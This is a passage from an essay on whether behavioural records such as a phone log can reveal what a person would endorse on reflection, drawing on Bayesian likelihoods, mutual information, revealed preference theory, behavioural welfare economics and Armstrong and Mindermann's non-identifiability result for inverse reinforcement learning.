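P(R | D) / P(not R | D) = [P(R) / P(not R)] × [P(D | R) / P(D | not R)]

P(D | R) is the probability of getting these data if R is true. The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. The data support R if this ratio is above 1, count against R if it is below 1, and leave the observer's probabilities unchanged if it is 1.

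In the jury study, the judge had rated the evidence strong in 98 of the 201 trials that ended in conviction (49%) and in 15 of the 87 that ended in acquittal (17%). A strong rating therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 in favour of conviction.

For Ana we have to make up the numbers. Suppose an observer begins with a probability of 0.5 that she would endorse her video evenings. He thinks that if she would, she watches videos on 70% of evenings, and that if she wouldn't, she watches on 40%. He also treats the evenings as independent once it is given which kind of person she is. There are 45 ways to choose which eight of the ten evenings she spends on videos, so the probability of exactly eight is:

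- if she would endorse them, 45 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3², or about 0.233;
- if she would not, 45 × 0.4⁸ × 0.6², or about 0.011.

The likelihood ratio is about 22, which raises the observer's probability from 0.5 to about 0.96. On these assumptions, he should be nearly sure how reflection would turn out, even though the log contains no record of any.

That calculation is for one particular log. *Mutual information* measures how much logs of a given kind tell an observer on average, before he knows which one he will get. The definition is:

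I(R; D) = Σ P(r, d) log₂ [ P(r, d) / (P(r) P(d)) ]

The sum is over every combination of an answer r (she would endorse the evenings, or she wouldn't) and a possible log d. The result is in bits, and an observer who finds the two answers equally likely has one bit of uncertainty. With the rates above, a log of one evening reduces his uncertainty by about 0.07 bits on average, and a log of ten evenings reduces it by about 0.47 bits, a little under half.

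Mutual information is zero only if R and D are statistically independent, so that every possible log has the same probability whether or not Ana would endorse her evenings. The sceptic's conclusion has to use "uninformative" in this sense. A weak or unreliable connection between behaviour and reflection makes the mutual information small, but not zero.

### When more evenings tell less

The observer may have overlooked something. Perhaps Ana opens the video app after dinner out of habit, before she has considered anything else. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a habit of this kind governs all ten evenings, and that it makes her watch on 90% of them whatever she would endorse. If the habit is in charge, eight evenings of videos have a probability of about 0.194 on either hypothesis. The overall probabilities are now:

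- if she would endorse her evenings, 0.7 × 0.233 + 0.3 × 0.194, or about 0.222;
- if she would not, 0.7 × 0.011 + 0.3 × 0.194, or about 0.066.

The ratio falls from 22 to about 3.4, and the probability that she would endorse her evenings falls from 0.96 to about 0.77. The average value of a ten-evening log also falls from 0.47 bits to about 0.25.

The possibility of a habit also has a stranger effect. Without it, every extra evening of videos makes it more probable that Ana would endorse them. With it, the probability is highest at seven evenings:

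| Video evenings out of ten | Probability she would endorse them, no habit possible | The same, with a 0.3 chance of a habit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.54 |

Watching on ten evenings out of ten is mostly evidence of a habit, because a habit would be expected to produce it, and the observer can't infer from a habit what she would endorse. Waiting wouldn't help him. If she goes on watching nine evenings in every ten, his probability that she would endorse watching is 0.63 after ten evenings, 0.55 after twenty and 0.52 after thirty. It keeps falling towards 0.5, where he started, as he becomes almost certain that she has a habit.

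Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed the same effect in other settings. They imagine a Roman pot dug up in Britain. A test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time, so it is worth repeating. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element that the test detects, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. If every result is positive, the probability that the pot is British rises until the fifth test and then declines towards one half. In their model of police identity parades, even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased against the suspect, ten witnesses who all pick him out are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

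Gunn and colleagues also describe two cases in which the effect changes. If 80% of the contaminated pots are British, the probability settles at 0.8 instead of 0.5. Similarly, if people who would endorse their video evenings are more likely to fall into the habit, then discovering Ana's habit is some evidence that she would endorse hers. If the test still works a little on contaminated pots, the probability dips and then recovers, given enough tests. So if Ana's habit gives way even slightly when she would disapprove of it, we can eventually tell from a long enough log whether she would.

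The return to 0.5 therefore depends on the special assumption that the habit is completely unconnected with what she would endorse. Where that is roughly true, the observer needs records of what she did when the habit had less chance to operate, such as during the week her phone was broken or on train journeys with no signal for videos.

### Do the numbers assume what they were meant to show?

The calculation shows how strong the log is as evidence if the rates of 70% and 40% are about right. It can't prove that the log is informative, because the observer chose the rates himself, and choosing two different rates already assumes that Ana's evenings depend on what she would endorse. The reason for thinking that the rates differ at all is the common cause.

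Which rate is higher also matters. Guilt might drive some people to their screens, so that those who would disapprove of their evenings watch more than those who would not. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the rates are 70% and 40% or the other way round. The two possibilities then cancel, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and Ana's log is uninformative however long it gets. If he is 90% confident that endorsement goes with more watching, the ratio for eight evenings is about 6.4, and his probability rises to 0.87.

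So a sceptic could succeed by persuading us that we have no idea how people's evenings are connected to what they would endorse. But that argument would depend on how little we know about people like Ana, which could change as we learn more, whereas premise 3 was supposed to follow just from the fact that records leave out reflection.

We cannot get the likelihoods the way the jury researchers did. They had both the judges' ratings and the verdicts, so they could count how often each rating went with each verdict. Nobody has a record of what people like Ana conclude under ideal conditions. An observer therefore has to assume some of the likelihoods, and it is doubtful whether behaviour alone can justify those assumptions. Ana's log is still informative, but interpreting it requires such assumptions.

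### The most that a record could show

The common cause also limits what records can show. Let S be Ana's present psychology, including everything she wants, believes and remembers, and how she reasons. Suppose that her log is connected with the result of her reflection only through S, so that someone who knew S completely would learn nothing more about the result by reading the log. In symbols, P(R | S, D) = P(R | S). A theorem called the *data-processing inequality* then applies:

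I(R; D) ≤ I(R; S)

If data bear on the outcome of reflection only through her present psychology, we cannot learn more about that outcome from the data than from the psychology itself. We can learn as much only if the data preserve everything in her psychology that bears on the outcome. Better analysis of the log cannot overcome this limit, because any summary or statistical model of the log depends on S only through the log.

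There may well be uncertainty about reflection that no data about present psychology can remove. Suppose that even a complete account of Ana's psychology would leave an observer with a probability of at most 0.9 for what she would conclude, because the rest depends on chance. If he has only her log, he should average the probabilities he would give for each state of mind that could have produced it. None of these is above 0.9, so their average can't be either, and the earlier figure of 0.96 would be too high.

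The simple version of Ana's case therefore implicitly assumes that her present psychology already settles whether she would endorse her evenings. With fixed rates of 70% and 40% and no habit, an observer with an endless log could know for certain whether she would. By the inequality, this is possible only if her present psychology already settles it. For anyone who doubts that assumption, the probabilities in the table are too extreme.

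The theorem's condition can also fail. Suppose Ana does not know that her father sits by the phone until ten, but his neighbour mentions it to the observer. If the ideal conditions include full information, Ana's idealized self would know it too, and it might change her conclusion. The neighbour's remark is then evidence about R that does not come through Ana's present psychology. If what matters is her actual reflection on Sunday, the same is true of a train ticket showing that her sister, who will be ready for an argument, is visiting that day. An observer with this information could predict Ana's conclusion better than someone who knew her mind perfectly and nothing else. We can restore the condition by including the relevant facts about her situation in S, but then the limit is higher than her psychology alone would set.

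### Predicting a conclusion and reaching one

Ana could not settle what she values by hearing the observer's forecast or by reading her own phone log. Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, explains why by distinguishing two kinds of question people ask about their own minds. A person answers a *theoretical* question, such as what she was about to do, by discovering a state of mind she already had. She answers a *deliberative* question, such as what she is going to do now, by making a decision or commitment. The observer's forecast could help Ana with a theoretical question, but she would still have to make up her mind. Similarly, a juror who learned that juries usually convict on similar evidence would not yet have decided how to vote.

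Carlsmith adds that even a perfectly accurate forecast would not settle the matter. In one example, an altruist learns that a novel with no falsehoods or logical errors regularly turns readers into egoists and would do the same to him. He knows exactly what he would think after reading it, but can still ask whether it would have enlightened or brainwashed him. Carlsmith also describes a friend who was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply reject that self, writing that "your counterfactual self does not bind you".

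Both points concern what Ana can properly do with a forecast about herself. Her observer, like the gambler's wife, can still rely on it. In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, Moran reports that two of his critics asked what is supposed to be wrong with taking a spectator's view of oneself. Any problem with doing so wouldn't affect Ana's observer, who is viewing someone else.

If Carlsmith is right that people may reject what their idealized selves would conclude, his argument challenges premise 1. On the idealizing view, that conclusion determines what a person values, so she could be wrong to reject it. If she is free to reject it, her values depend instead on what she actually decides to accept. But she would still make that decision with the desires and habits she has, and Carlsmith accepts that some such choices would be easier for her than others, and some impossible. So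 an observer could hope to predict these choices too, at least roughly.

He should be careful about telling Ana the result. She might go along with the forecast because it sounds authoritative, or defy it because she dislikes being predictable. Either way, telling her could make a correct probability wrong.

Ana also uses evidence in her own thinking. John Wentworth and David Lorell think that people have beliefs about their own values and revise them on evidence, much as they revise other beliefs. On their account the evidence is *reward*, roughly the brain's signals of enjoyment or disgust. Someone tries a new dish, enjoys it, and comes to think it good. Then she learns it is made of ant larvae, feels disgusted, and thinks less of it. Later she decides that the disgust comes from an automatic aversion to putting insects in her mouth and is therefore weaker evidence about her values than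 she had thought, so she partly returns to her first opinion.

The observer reasoned this way when he considered that a habit might explain Ana's evenings. Ana could do the same on Sunday by asking whether her guilt shows that she values the calls or only that her mother used to scold her about them. Wentworth and Lorell's account fits most easily with the discovery view, although they leave open when such a belief is about a real value. But someone who holds the making view can accept a good part of it, because it would be sensible for Ana to find out whether she enjoys talking to her father before she commits herself to anything.

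### What Ana would value and what she values now

On the idealizing view, what Ana values now is what she would value after reflecting, so evidence from the log about what she would value is also evidence about what she values now. Similarly, a glass on a shelf is fragile now because it would break if it fell, so evidence that it would break is evidence that it is fragile now.

On the making view, the objection is sometimes correct. A defendant who will almost certainly be found guilty is not yet a convict. Similarly, if what comes first for Ana isn't settled until she reflects on Sunday, the observer's 0.77 on Friday is the probability that she will come to endorse her video evenings. He would be wrong to tell her father that she already endorses them.

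That mistake does not help the sceptic much, because Ana's records cannot leave out a value that she does not yet have. Where she has already reflected, her conclusions help cause what she does now. If she decided last year that she owed her father more of her time, and has visited him every month since, the visits are effects of the value she formed then, so they are ordinary evidence of it.

An observer may need to know what someone would conclude on reflection or what she has already committed herself to, depending on why he is asking. A doctor who applies substituted judgment to an unconscious patient needs to predict what she would conclude, even if she never considered the question while she was well. A friend deciding on Friday whether to hold Ana to her word needs to know what she has already committed herself to, and should not rely on a forecast of what she will think on Sunday.

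## What choices reveal, and what economists assume in reading them

Anyone who infers Ana's values from her phone log has to assume something about how the way she spends her evenings relates to what she would endorse. Economists make similar assumptions when they infer preferences from purchases, and have stated many of them precisely.

### Preferences without psychology

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson tried to avoid making any assumptions about the mind. Economists at the time explained what people buy by appealing to preferences or utility, which many of them thought nobody could measure (Beck 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*). Samuelson wanted to derive the same results from restrictions on observable choices.

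Economists now call his main restriction the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. Suppose a person buys a basket of goods x when she could have afforded a different basket y. According to the axiom, she will buy y only when x costs more than she is spending. If she buys x at prices p and y at prices q, and p·x is the cost of x at prices p, the axiom is:

if p·x ≥ p·y, then q·x > q·y

Suppose Ana spends $100 a month on cinema tickets and train trips to see her father. In March, a trip costs $20 and a film costs $10, and she buys four trips and two films. In April, the prices swap.

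- If she buys six trips and two films in April, she satisfies the axiom. That basket would have cost $140 in March, so her March purchase was no sign that she liked it less.
- If she buys two trips and four films in April, she breaks the axiom. Each month's basket would have cost only $80 in the other month, so in each month she passed over the basket she chose in the other.

The weak axiom compares two baskets at a time. Carlsmith's traveller, whose preferences among three cities go in a circle, never reverses a choice between two of them, so she doesn't break the axiom. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker added a restriction that rules out such circles. He showed that if a shopper's purchases obey the restrictions, she buys what she would buy if she were maximising some utility function. In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Economists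 use such functions to predict what people will choose in situations not yet observed.

These are impressive results, but consistent choices are not a sign that the person endorses them. Someone who watched videos every evening and regretted it every night would satisfy the weak axiom. Ana seems to break it, because she chose videos on eight evenings and a call on two, apparently from the same two options. An economist could reply that she is indifferent between them, that her choices contain random error, or that the options were not really the same, perhaps because she was less tired on the two evenings when she called. The last reply preserves the axiom only by assuming that tiredness matters to her.

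### Polite guests and kept promises

Amartya Sen argued in his 1993 article *Internal Consistency of Choice* that sensible people can break such axioms. He describes a guest who politely leaves the last apple in the bowl, but would take an apple if there were two. Adding a second apple reverses her choice between an apple and nothing. Sen also imagines an acquaintance who invites you to tea. You might accept, but decline if he offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because you would learn something about him from the longer menu. An economist can restore consistency by describing the guest's option as "taking the last apple", but he has to know about her manners to know that this description is right.

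Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) distinguishes two motives, *sympathy* and *commitment*. If hearing about torture makes you ill and you try to stop it, you are acting partly for your own relief, which Sen calls sympathy. If it makes you no worse off but you try to stop it because you think it wrong, you are acting from commitment. A person who acts from commitment may knowingly choose something worse for her. Ana might call her father because she promised to, on an evening when she would be happier watching videos.

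This is a serious problem for an economist who wants to measure Ana's welfare by her choices. It is a smaller problem for someone who wants to know what she values, since keeping promises to her father may be one of the things she values. But that person still has to find out whether she called out of commitment or because she enjoys talking to her father.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman also thinks that economists should not equate preference with either choice or welfare. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024), he points out that a voter can prefer that one party control the Senate even though she cannot choose the result and is sure it won't affect her own interests. He defines a preference as a ranking of alternatives by everything the person takes to be relevant. On this definition, Ana's promise helps determine her ranking, rather than giving her a reason to act against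 it.

### Why beliefs matter

Hausman's best-known objection to revealed preference theory is that we can infer a preference from a choice only if we know what the chooser believes. In an example he takes from Francesco Guala, Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. If Ana thinks her father goes to bed at eight, spending her evenings watching videos does not show that she prefers them to talking to him.

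Mistaken beliefs can also spoil predictions. Beck repeats an example in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes eating wasabi this way would probably be wrong about what he will do next time. People can act from fear of what others will do, too. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) gives the case of a man who joins a riot against the government. He evidently prefers joining to staying out, but he may not want a new government. He may just think staying out is dangerous.

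*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) accepts that economists need to know something about a person's beliefs, but only to describe her options. On this approach, Tony chose among the restaurants he thought were open, and Vesuvio was not one of them. Once we have described his options correctly, a preference can still be nothing more than a pattern in his choices. According to Beck, Thoma requires the description to fit what the person believes about her actions and their consequences, and to include any feature she perceives that would affect her choice. So if Ana thinks her father is asleep, she isn't choosing between a video and a conversation with him.

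Thoma sees several advantages in this. Choices are the main data economists have. Economists also don't have to take sides in disputes about how the mind works, and their theory can apply to people who make decisions in very different ways.

Beck objects that the second condition reintroduces motives. A description of Ana's options should include her father's bedtime but not the colour of her phone, and the obvious explanation is that she cares only about the first. If so, an economist who describes her options correctly is already using information about what motivates her. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to do without such information. But Thoma could answer that we can sometimes discover which features matter, without knowing why, by changing them one at a time and seeing whether the person's choice changes. Ana's ten evenings are too few and too alike for such a test.

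Whether Thoma or Hausman is right makes little difference to the question of what Ana values. Thoma treats her preference for videos as a pattern in her choices, which leaves open whether she would endorse it. Hausman treats it as a state of mind, but he allows that a ranking can rest on a whim and might not survive more careful thought. So an economist could be right about what Ana prefers at nine in the evening without knowing what she values.

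### When choices conflict

Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked students to value a coffee mug. Some students chose between the mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug first and then said whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Everyone could leave with either the mug or the money, so only the way the choice was presented, its *frame*, was different. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, report median valuations of $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers.

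Suppose one student, Ben, would give either answer, depending on the frame. (In the experiment, each student faced only one frame.) An organiser wants him to end up with whichever he prefers, the mug or $5. *Behavioural welfare economists*, who study welfare when people choose inconsistently, have two main ways of advising her.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel keep only the rankings that hold in every admissible frame. They separate a person's options from the *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that may affect his choice but the analyst treats as irrelevant to his welfare. For Ben, the ancillary condition is whether he is choosing or selling. In both frames he ranks the mug above any sum under $3.12 and below any sum over $7.12. For sums in between, his choices in the two frames conflict, so the organiser can't use the method to decide about $5.

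The analyst can narrow the gap by excluding suspect choices, such as those people make when they cannot pay attention, process information or carry out what they intend. If there were evidence that sellers misunderstood the offer, she could drop the selling frame, value the mug at $3.12 and give Ben the money. Without such evidence, she has to accept that there is no answer. This cautious method can leave out most of what we want to know. If Ana calls her father whenever her phone opens on her contacts, and watches videos whenever it opens on the video app, the method cannot rank calling him against watching videos unless we have a reason to exclude one of the screens.

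Other economists assume that Ben has a stable preference and model the mistake that hides it. Let v be the true value of the mug to him in dollars. One model is that he weighs a loss λ times as heavily as a gain, and that he regards selling the mug as a loss:

- as a chooser, he values the mug at v = $3.12;
- as a seller, he asks for λv = $7.12, so λ is about 2.3.

If the extra weight on losses is a mistake, the analyst corrects it by setting λ to 1. The mug is then worth $3.12 to Ben, and the organiser should give him the $5.

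But another analyst might think that people don't appreciate a mug until they are holding it. In her model, sellers state the true value, v = $7.12, and choosers state only a fraction of it, about 0.44, so Ben should get the mug. Both models fit his answers perfectly, but which answer counts as the mistake depends on the model. Infante and colleagues observe that we can agree it is irrational for the frame to matter so much without knowing whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. An impossibility theorem shows that this difficulty applies to behaviour in general.

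The same problem can arise in a hospital. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient had answered a survey about risky treatments, but her answers were inconsistent. Bleichrodt and his colleagues propose using the answers to estimate how much she distorts probabilities and exaggerates losses, then calculating what she would choose without those distortions. This gives the doctor a definite answer, but it is the right one only if these really are distortions. A patient who gives extra weight to losing her sight may think the loss deserves it.

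Some mistakes are much less controversial. Infante and colleagues accept that people who buy the same energy on a more expensive tariff have probably made a mistake, because we can safely assume they would rather pay less. We have no comparable standard for judging choices about mugs or Ana's evenings.

### A rational agent inside the person

Infante and colleagues also object to the assumption that Ben has a stable preference that the analyst can recover. In their view, economists who model mistakes treat a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The shell produces inconsistent choices, while the agent's preferences are always consistent. But the economists do not explain how this agent reasons, or why its reasoning would produce preferences that never depend on the frame.

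They illustrate the problem with Joe, who is more likely to choose cream cake in a cafeteria when it is prominently displayed. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is like Joe but has extraordinary intelligence, memory and self-control, and far more information. It isn't obvious why the cake's position would have no effect on SuperReasoner. The display affects how much attention Joe gives to the pleasure of eating cake, and even perfect reasoning may not settle how much attention that pleasure deserves. Psychologists can explain Joe's choice by describing what he attends to, and calling one distribution of attention correct adds nothing to their explanation.

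If this is right, Joe may have no true preference between cake and fruit for economists to measure.

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions these criticisms. He thinks we can attribute to Joe a purified preference, one free of the effects of his mistakes, without supposing that he has a rational agent inside him. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can conclude that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets do. For Hausman, a purified preference is "an account, which the agent can affirm or dispute, of what matters most" to him. We therefore have evidence besides Joe's choices, because he can also tell us that we have misunderstood him.

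*'On the Econ within'*, a rejoinder by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), adds to the story. Joe cares about his health and appearance, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that life should have some spontaneity. When he sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had brought too little money for cake and had to settle for fruit, he might have regretted that instead. Which Joe should affirm or dispute the account? We could ask him which situation shows his true self, but his answer might depend on where he was when we asked.

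This shows only that what a person affirms can depend on the situation. Suppose Joe gave the same account of himself when hungry and when full, and kept to it after a friend had made the case for cake. Hausman could then say what matters most to Joe without relying on any hidden agent. If Joe's account changed each time, an idealizer would have to explain which conditions count and why, and someone who holds the making view might say that Joe has not yet settled what he values. So the dispute is partly about facts we could discover by asking people more than once. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) did something similar in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* when they showed students their inconsistent choices and let the students revise them.

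A later defence of purification, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, also tries to avoid the inner agent. It relies on *structural* rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of *procedural* rationality (how she reasons), so we need not imagine a perfect reasoner inside Ben. But he could make his attitudes fit together either by asking less when he sells the mug or by offering more when he chooses it, so we could not work out from coherence alone what the mug is worth to him.

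### Testing whether a choice was a mistake

Both methods would work better if economists had a reliable test for mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel could use it to decide which choices to exclude, and the modellers could use it to decide what to correct. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three candidate tests in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions.

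They call a choice *improvable* if someone who had the same information, fully knew the chooser's aims and could pursue them perfectly would choose differently. The term covers more than mistakes. A shopper who saves time by buying a familiar brand may be acting sensibly, even though someone with unlimited patience could have found her a better product.

Economists usually exclude the choices that fail a test and treat the rest as evidence of what the person wants. They do not assume that all the remaining choices are good, since a different test might exclude some of them. Bernheim and colleagues therefore think it is worse for a test to exclude a good choice than to keep one that could be improved.

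Much of their analysis concerns two patterns in how people gamble. Many people turn down small bets that are in their favour. Many also show the *common ratio effect*. For example, someone may prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair of gambles is the same as the first with every probability divided by four, so according to standard theory she should make the same choice in both. The researchers wanted to know whether such people are making improvable choices or simply dislike risk in this way. The tests gave conflicting answers:

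| Test | When it counts a choice as improvable | Result for the two patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Characterization assessment | The person misunderstood the options or their consequences | No evidence that they are improvable |
| Decision confidence | The person has little confidence in her choice | People who *lack* the patterns are the ones making improvable choices |
| Pattern matching | The same pattern appears in a similar task where it is plainly an error | The patterns are improvable |

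Each test also had its own faults. The assessment of people's understanding missed a substantial share of improvable choices when Bernheim and colleagues checked it on risk-free tasks, where they could tell objectively which choices were improvable. Low confidence often had nothing to do with a poor decision. Some people were unsure because a gamble might turn out badly, and others because they found the options almost equally good. Pattern matching was misleading partly because some people thought the risk-free tasks involved risk. When people understood that there was no risk, the patterns were much weaker in those tasks but remained strong in the gambles.

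The tests could go wrong with Ana. We could ask whether she knew that her father was awake and how long she expected to watch. If she was wrong about either, we would have a reason to discount that evening. If she said at nine o'clock that she wasn't confident about her choice, she might be about to make a mistake, or she might just find the choice hard. We could also offer her money to stop watching after ten minutes. But if she carried on and lost the money, we would still have to show that the same weakness explained the evenings without money at stake.

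Bernheim and colleagues distinguish misunderstanding the options, failing to choose the best one by one's own standards, and having the wrong standards. They doubt that evidence could ever prove that someone's standards are wrong. If she understands her options and chooses well by her own standards, what could show that she should have wanted something else? So the tests can at most show that Ana misunderstood her options or failed to choose what was best by her own standards. To show the latter, we would already have to know something about her standards.

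### What people use and what they endorse

This question matters in practice to social media companies, because they can rank posts either by what users engage with or by what users say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues compared the two approaches for 806 users of Twitter, now X. In February 2023, they collected posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had chosen for each user, along with the latest posts from the accounts the user followed. They then asked each user about the posts, including whether the user wanted to see more like them.

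Of the political posts that the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. But users did not prefer the algorithm's political posts. When the researchers re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted, the feed contained less anger and less hostility towards political opponents. It may also have contained more posts that users already agreed with. The researchers only re-ranked posts they had already collected, so we don't know whether people would still endorse such a feed after using it for a month.

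For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. They concentrated on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for themselves, and did not pay them to do so. Over the experiment, this group spent about 22 minutes a day less on those apps, a reduction of 16%. People who did not want to use their phones less would have had little reason to set limits that stopped them.

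The researchers also paid a randomly chosen group to use the apps less for three weeks. During that time, the group used them 56 minutes less per day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used them 19 minutes less per day, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit.

Using an economic model, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Their estimate relies on the kind of purified preference that Infante and colleagues criticise. The researchers observed the limits people set and the minutes they spent, but had to assume that a person knows what she wants better when she plans ahead than when she has the phone in her hand. That is plausible for many people, and perhaps for Ana. But the limit might be the mistake if she set it on Sunday because she felt guilty after talking to her sister, and ignored it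 on Monday because she needed the rest.

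## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

If Ana sets a time limit on Sunday and ignores it on Monday, one of those acts may be a mistake. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour cannot show which without further assumptions, even if we know what she would do in every possible situation. They were studying *inverse reinforcement learning*, the part of machine learning that develops methods for inferring an agent's goals from its actions. But the proof doesn't depend on who is doing the inferring, so it applies equally to economists, doctors and relatives.

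### Two unknowns behind one record

In their model, a *reward function* R gives the value to Ana of each action in each situation, on a scale from −1 to 1. A *planner* p is the rule, with all its biases, that turns her reward function into actions. Together they produce her *policy* π, a complete list of what she does in each situation:

p(R) = π

An observer can at best learn the policy, but he wants to know the reward function. He is like someone who knows that two numbers add up to ten and wants to know the first number.

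Suppose that Ana was tired on the eight evenings when she watched videos and rested on the two when she called, and that she always behaves this way. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her policy. He can predict what she will do every future evening, so he would learn nothing by watching her again.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because we can choose the planner that produces Ana's policy whatever she values. So Ana might value only her father, or only videos, or eating bricks, and some planner would still make her spend her evenings exactly as she does. Conversely, for any theory of her biases that allows her policy at all, we can find values to go with it.

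We can count the possibilities in a small version of the problem. Suppose the only questions are which option Ana values more when she is rested and which she values more when she is tired. There are four possible answers and four possible policies. A planner assigns one policy to each answer, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners and 4 × 256 = 1,024 combinations of planner and values. Ana's policy rules out three quarters of these combinations, but each of the four answers is still consistent with her policy under 64 planners. An observer who initially thought all the planners equally likely would be just as unsure what she values as before.

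His evidence still has some content, because it tells him which values go with which planners. The difficulty shows up in the formula for the likelihood of her policy, given her values:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum is over all planners, and P(p) is the probability the observer gives to planner p before he looks at the data. P(p) does not come from behaviour. Ana's earlier observer in effect chose it when he assumed that she would watch videos on 70% of evenings if she would endorse them and on 40% if she wouldn't. If he treats all 256 planners as equally likely, the likelihood ratio between any two answers is 1, and he learns nothing about her values from her policy. If he thinks some planners are more likely than others, her policy can be very informative. So the theorem supports the claim that behaviour needs interpretation, but not the stronger claim that it is uninformative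 whatever we assume.

### Five explanations of the same evenings

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate* explanations, which fit any policy perfectly but hardly anyone would believe. The table applies them to Ana and adds two that are more plausible.

| Explanation | What Ana values | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent rule-follower | Nothing | Watches when tired and calls when rested, whatever she values |
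| Perfectly rational | Whatever she does each evening | Takes the option she values most |
| Perfectly anti-rational | The opposite of whatever she does | Takes the option she values least |
| Weak when tired | Calls, on every evening | Takes the better option when rested and the worse one when tired |
| Mirror image of the last | Videos, on every evening | Takes the worse option when rested and the better one when tired |

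In the model, the perfectly rational Ana gets a reward of 1 for doing what she does and 0 for doing anything else. On this explanation, she wanted both to ignore her own time limit and to regret it afterwards. The anti-rational Ana gets −1 for doing what she does and always picks the action with the lowest reward, so she makes a mistake every evening.

The last two explanations are the ones people would seriously argue about. The mirror image describes a familiar kind of person, although it sounds odd as a formula. This person values her hour of rest more than calling her father, and calls him only when she has enough energy to feel guilty.

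What could this uncertainty cost Ana? Suppose a helper arranges her evenings for her, and measure his *regret*, which is the difference between the best result possible by her reward function and the result he achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved about corrupted reward signals:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

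For any plan π the helper chooses, there is some reward function under which his regret is at least half of the worst possible regret. On a single evening, for example, the worst possible regret is 2, when he picks an option worth −1 to her and the other was worth 1. If he always arranges a call, he risks this regret. If he tosses a coin, he gets 0 on average when the options are worth −1 and 1, so his expected regret is 1, half the maximum. No other plan has a better worst case.

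This bound is alarming only if we consider every reward function plausible. We can't infer from it how well a helper would do if he ruled out the possibility that Ana wants the opposite of everything she does.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference favours the silly explanations of Ana's evenings rather than ruling them out.

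They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. The usual way to turn this into probabilities is to halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length. An explanation 20 bits longer than its rival therefore starts out about a million times less probable.

No explanation that fits can be much simpler than Ana's policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. The degenerate explanations are only slightly more complex than the policy. The rule-follower explanation adds a short instruction to ignore what she values, and the perfectly rational one adds an instruction to reward her for following the policy. So these are among the simplest explanations available.

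We can also reverse any explanation by putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function. The two signs cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer. Even if we could exclude the degenerate explanations, we couldn't use simplicity to tell whether Ana gives in to weakness when she is tired or to guilt when she is rested.

The argument also requires that the explanations we find believable are more complex than the degenerate ones. This is plausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and say that much of their argument for it is qualitative. In one experiment on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A believable planner would have to include how strong this bias is for each person and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also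 have to classify some behaviour as error, and people do this differently. Americans and Indians explain the same acts in systematically different ways, and a person's judgements about her own values can change with the order of the questions. We therefore need information that isn't in the policy to specify one set of judgements.

The result about simplicity also depends on the programming language. We could design a language in which the single character "0" means that Ana is weak when tired, and every other explanation takes a million characters. The believable explanation would then be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing the signs of both, take only short programs. How short they must be is a matter of intuition, and nobody has a settled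 account of what makes a language reasonable, so they call their simplicity results semi-formal. The first theorem does not depend on the choice of language.

The special language favours the right explanation only because its designer decided in advance which of Ana's evenings were mistakes, so this gives us little reason to hope that simplicity is enough.

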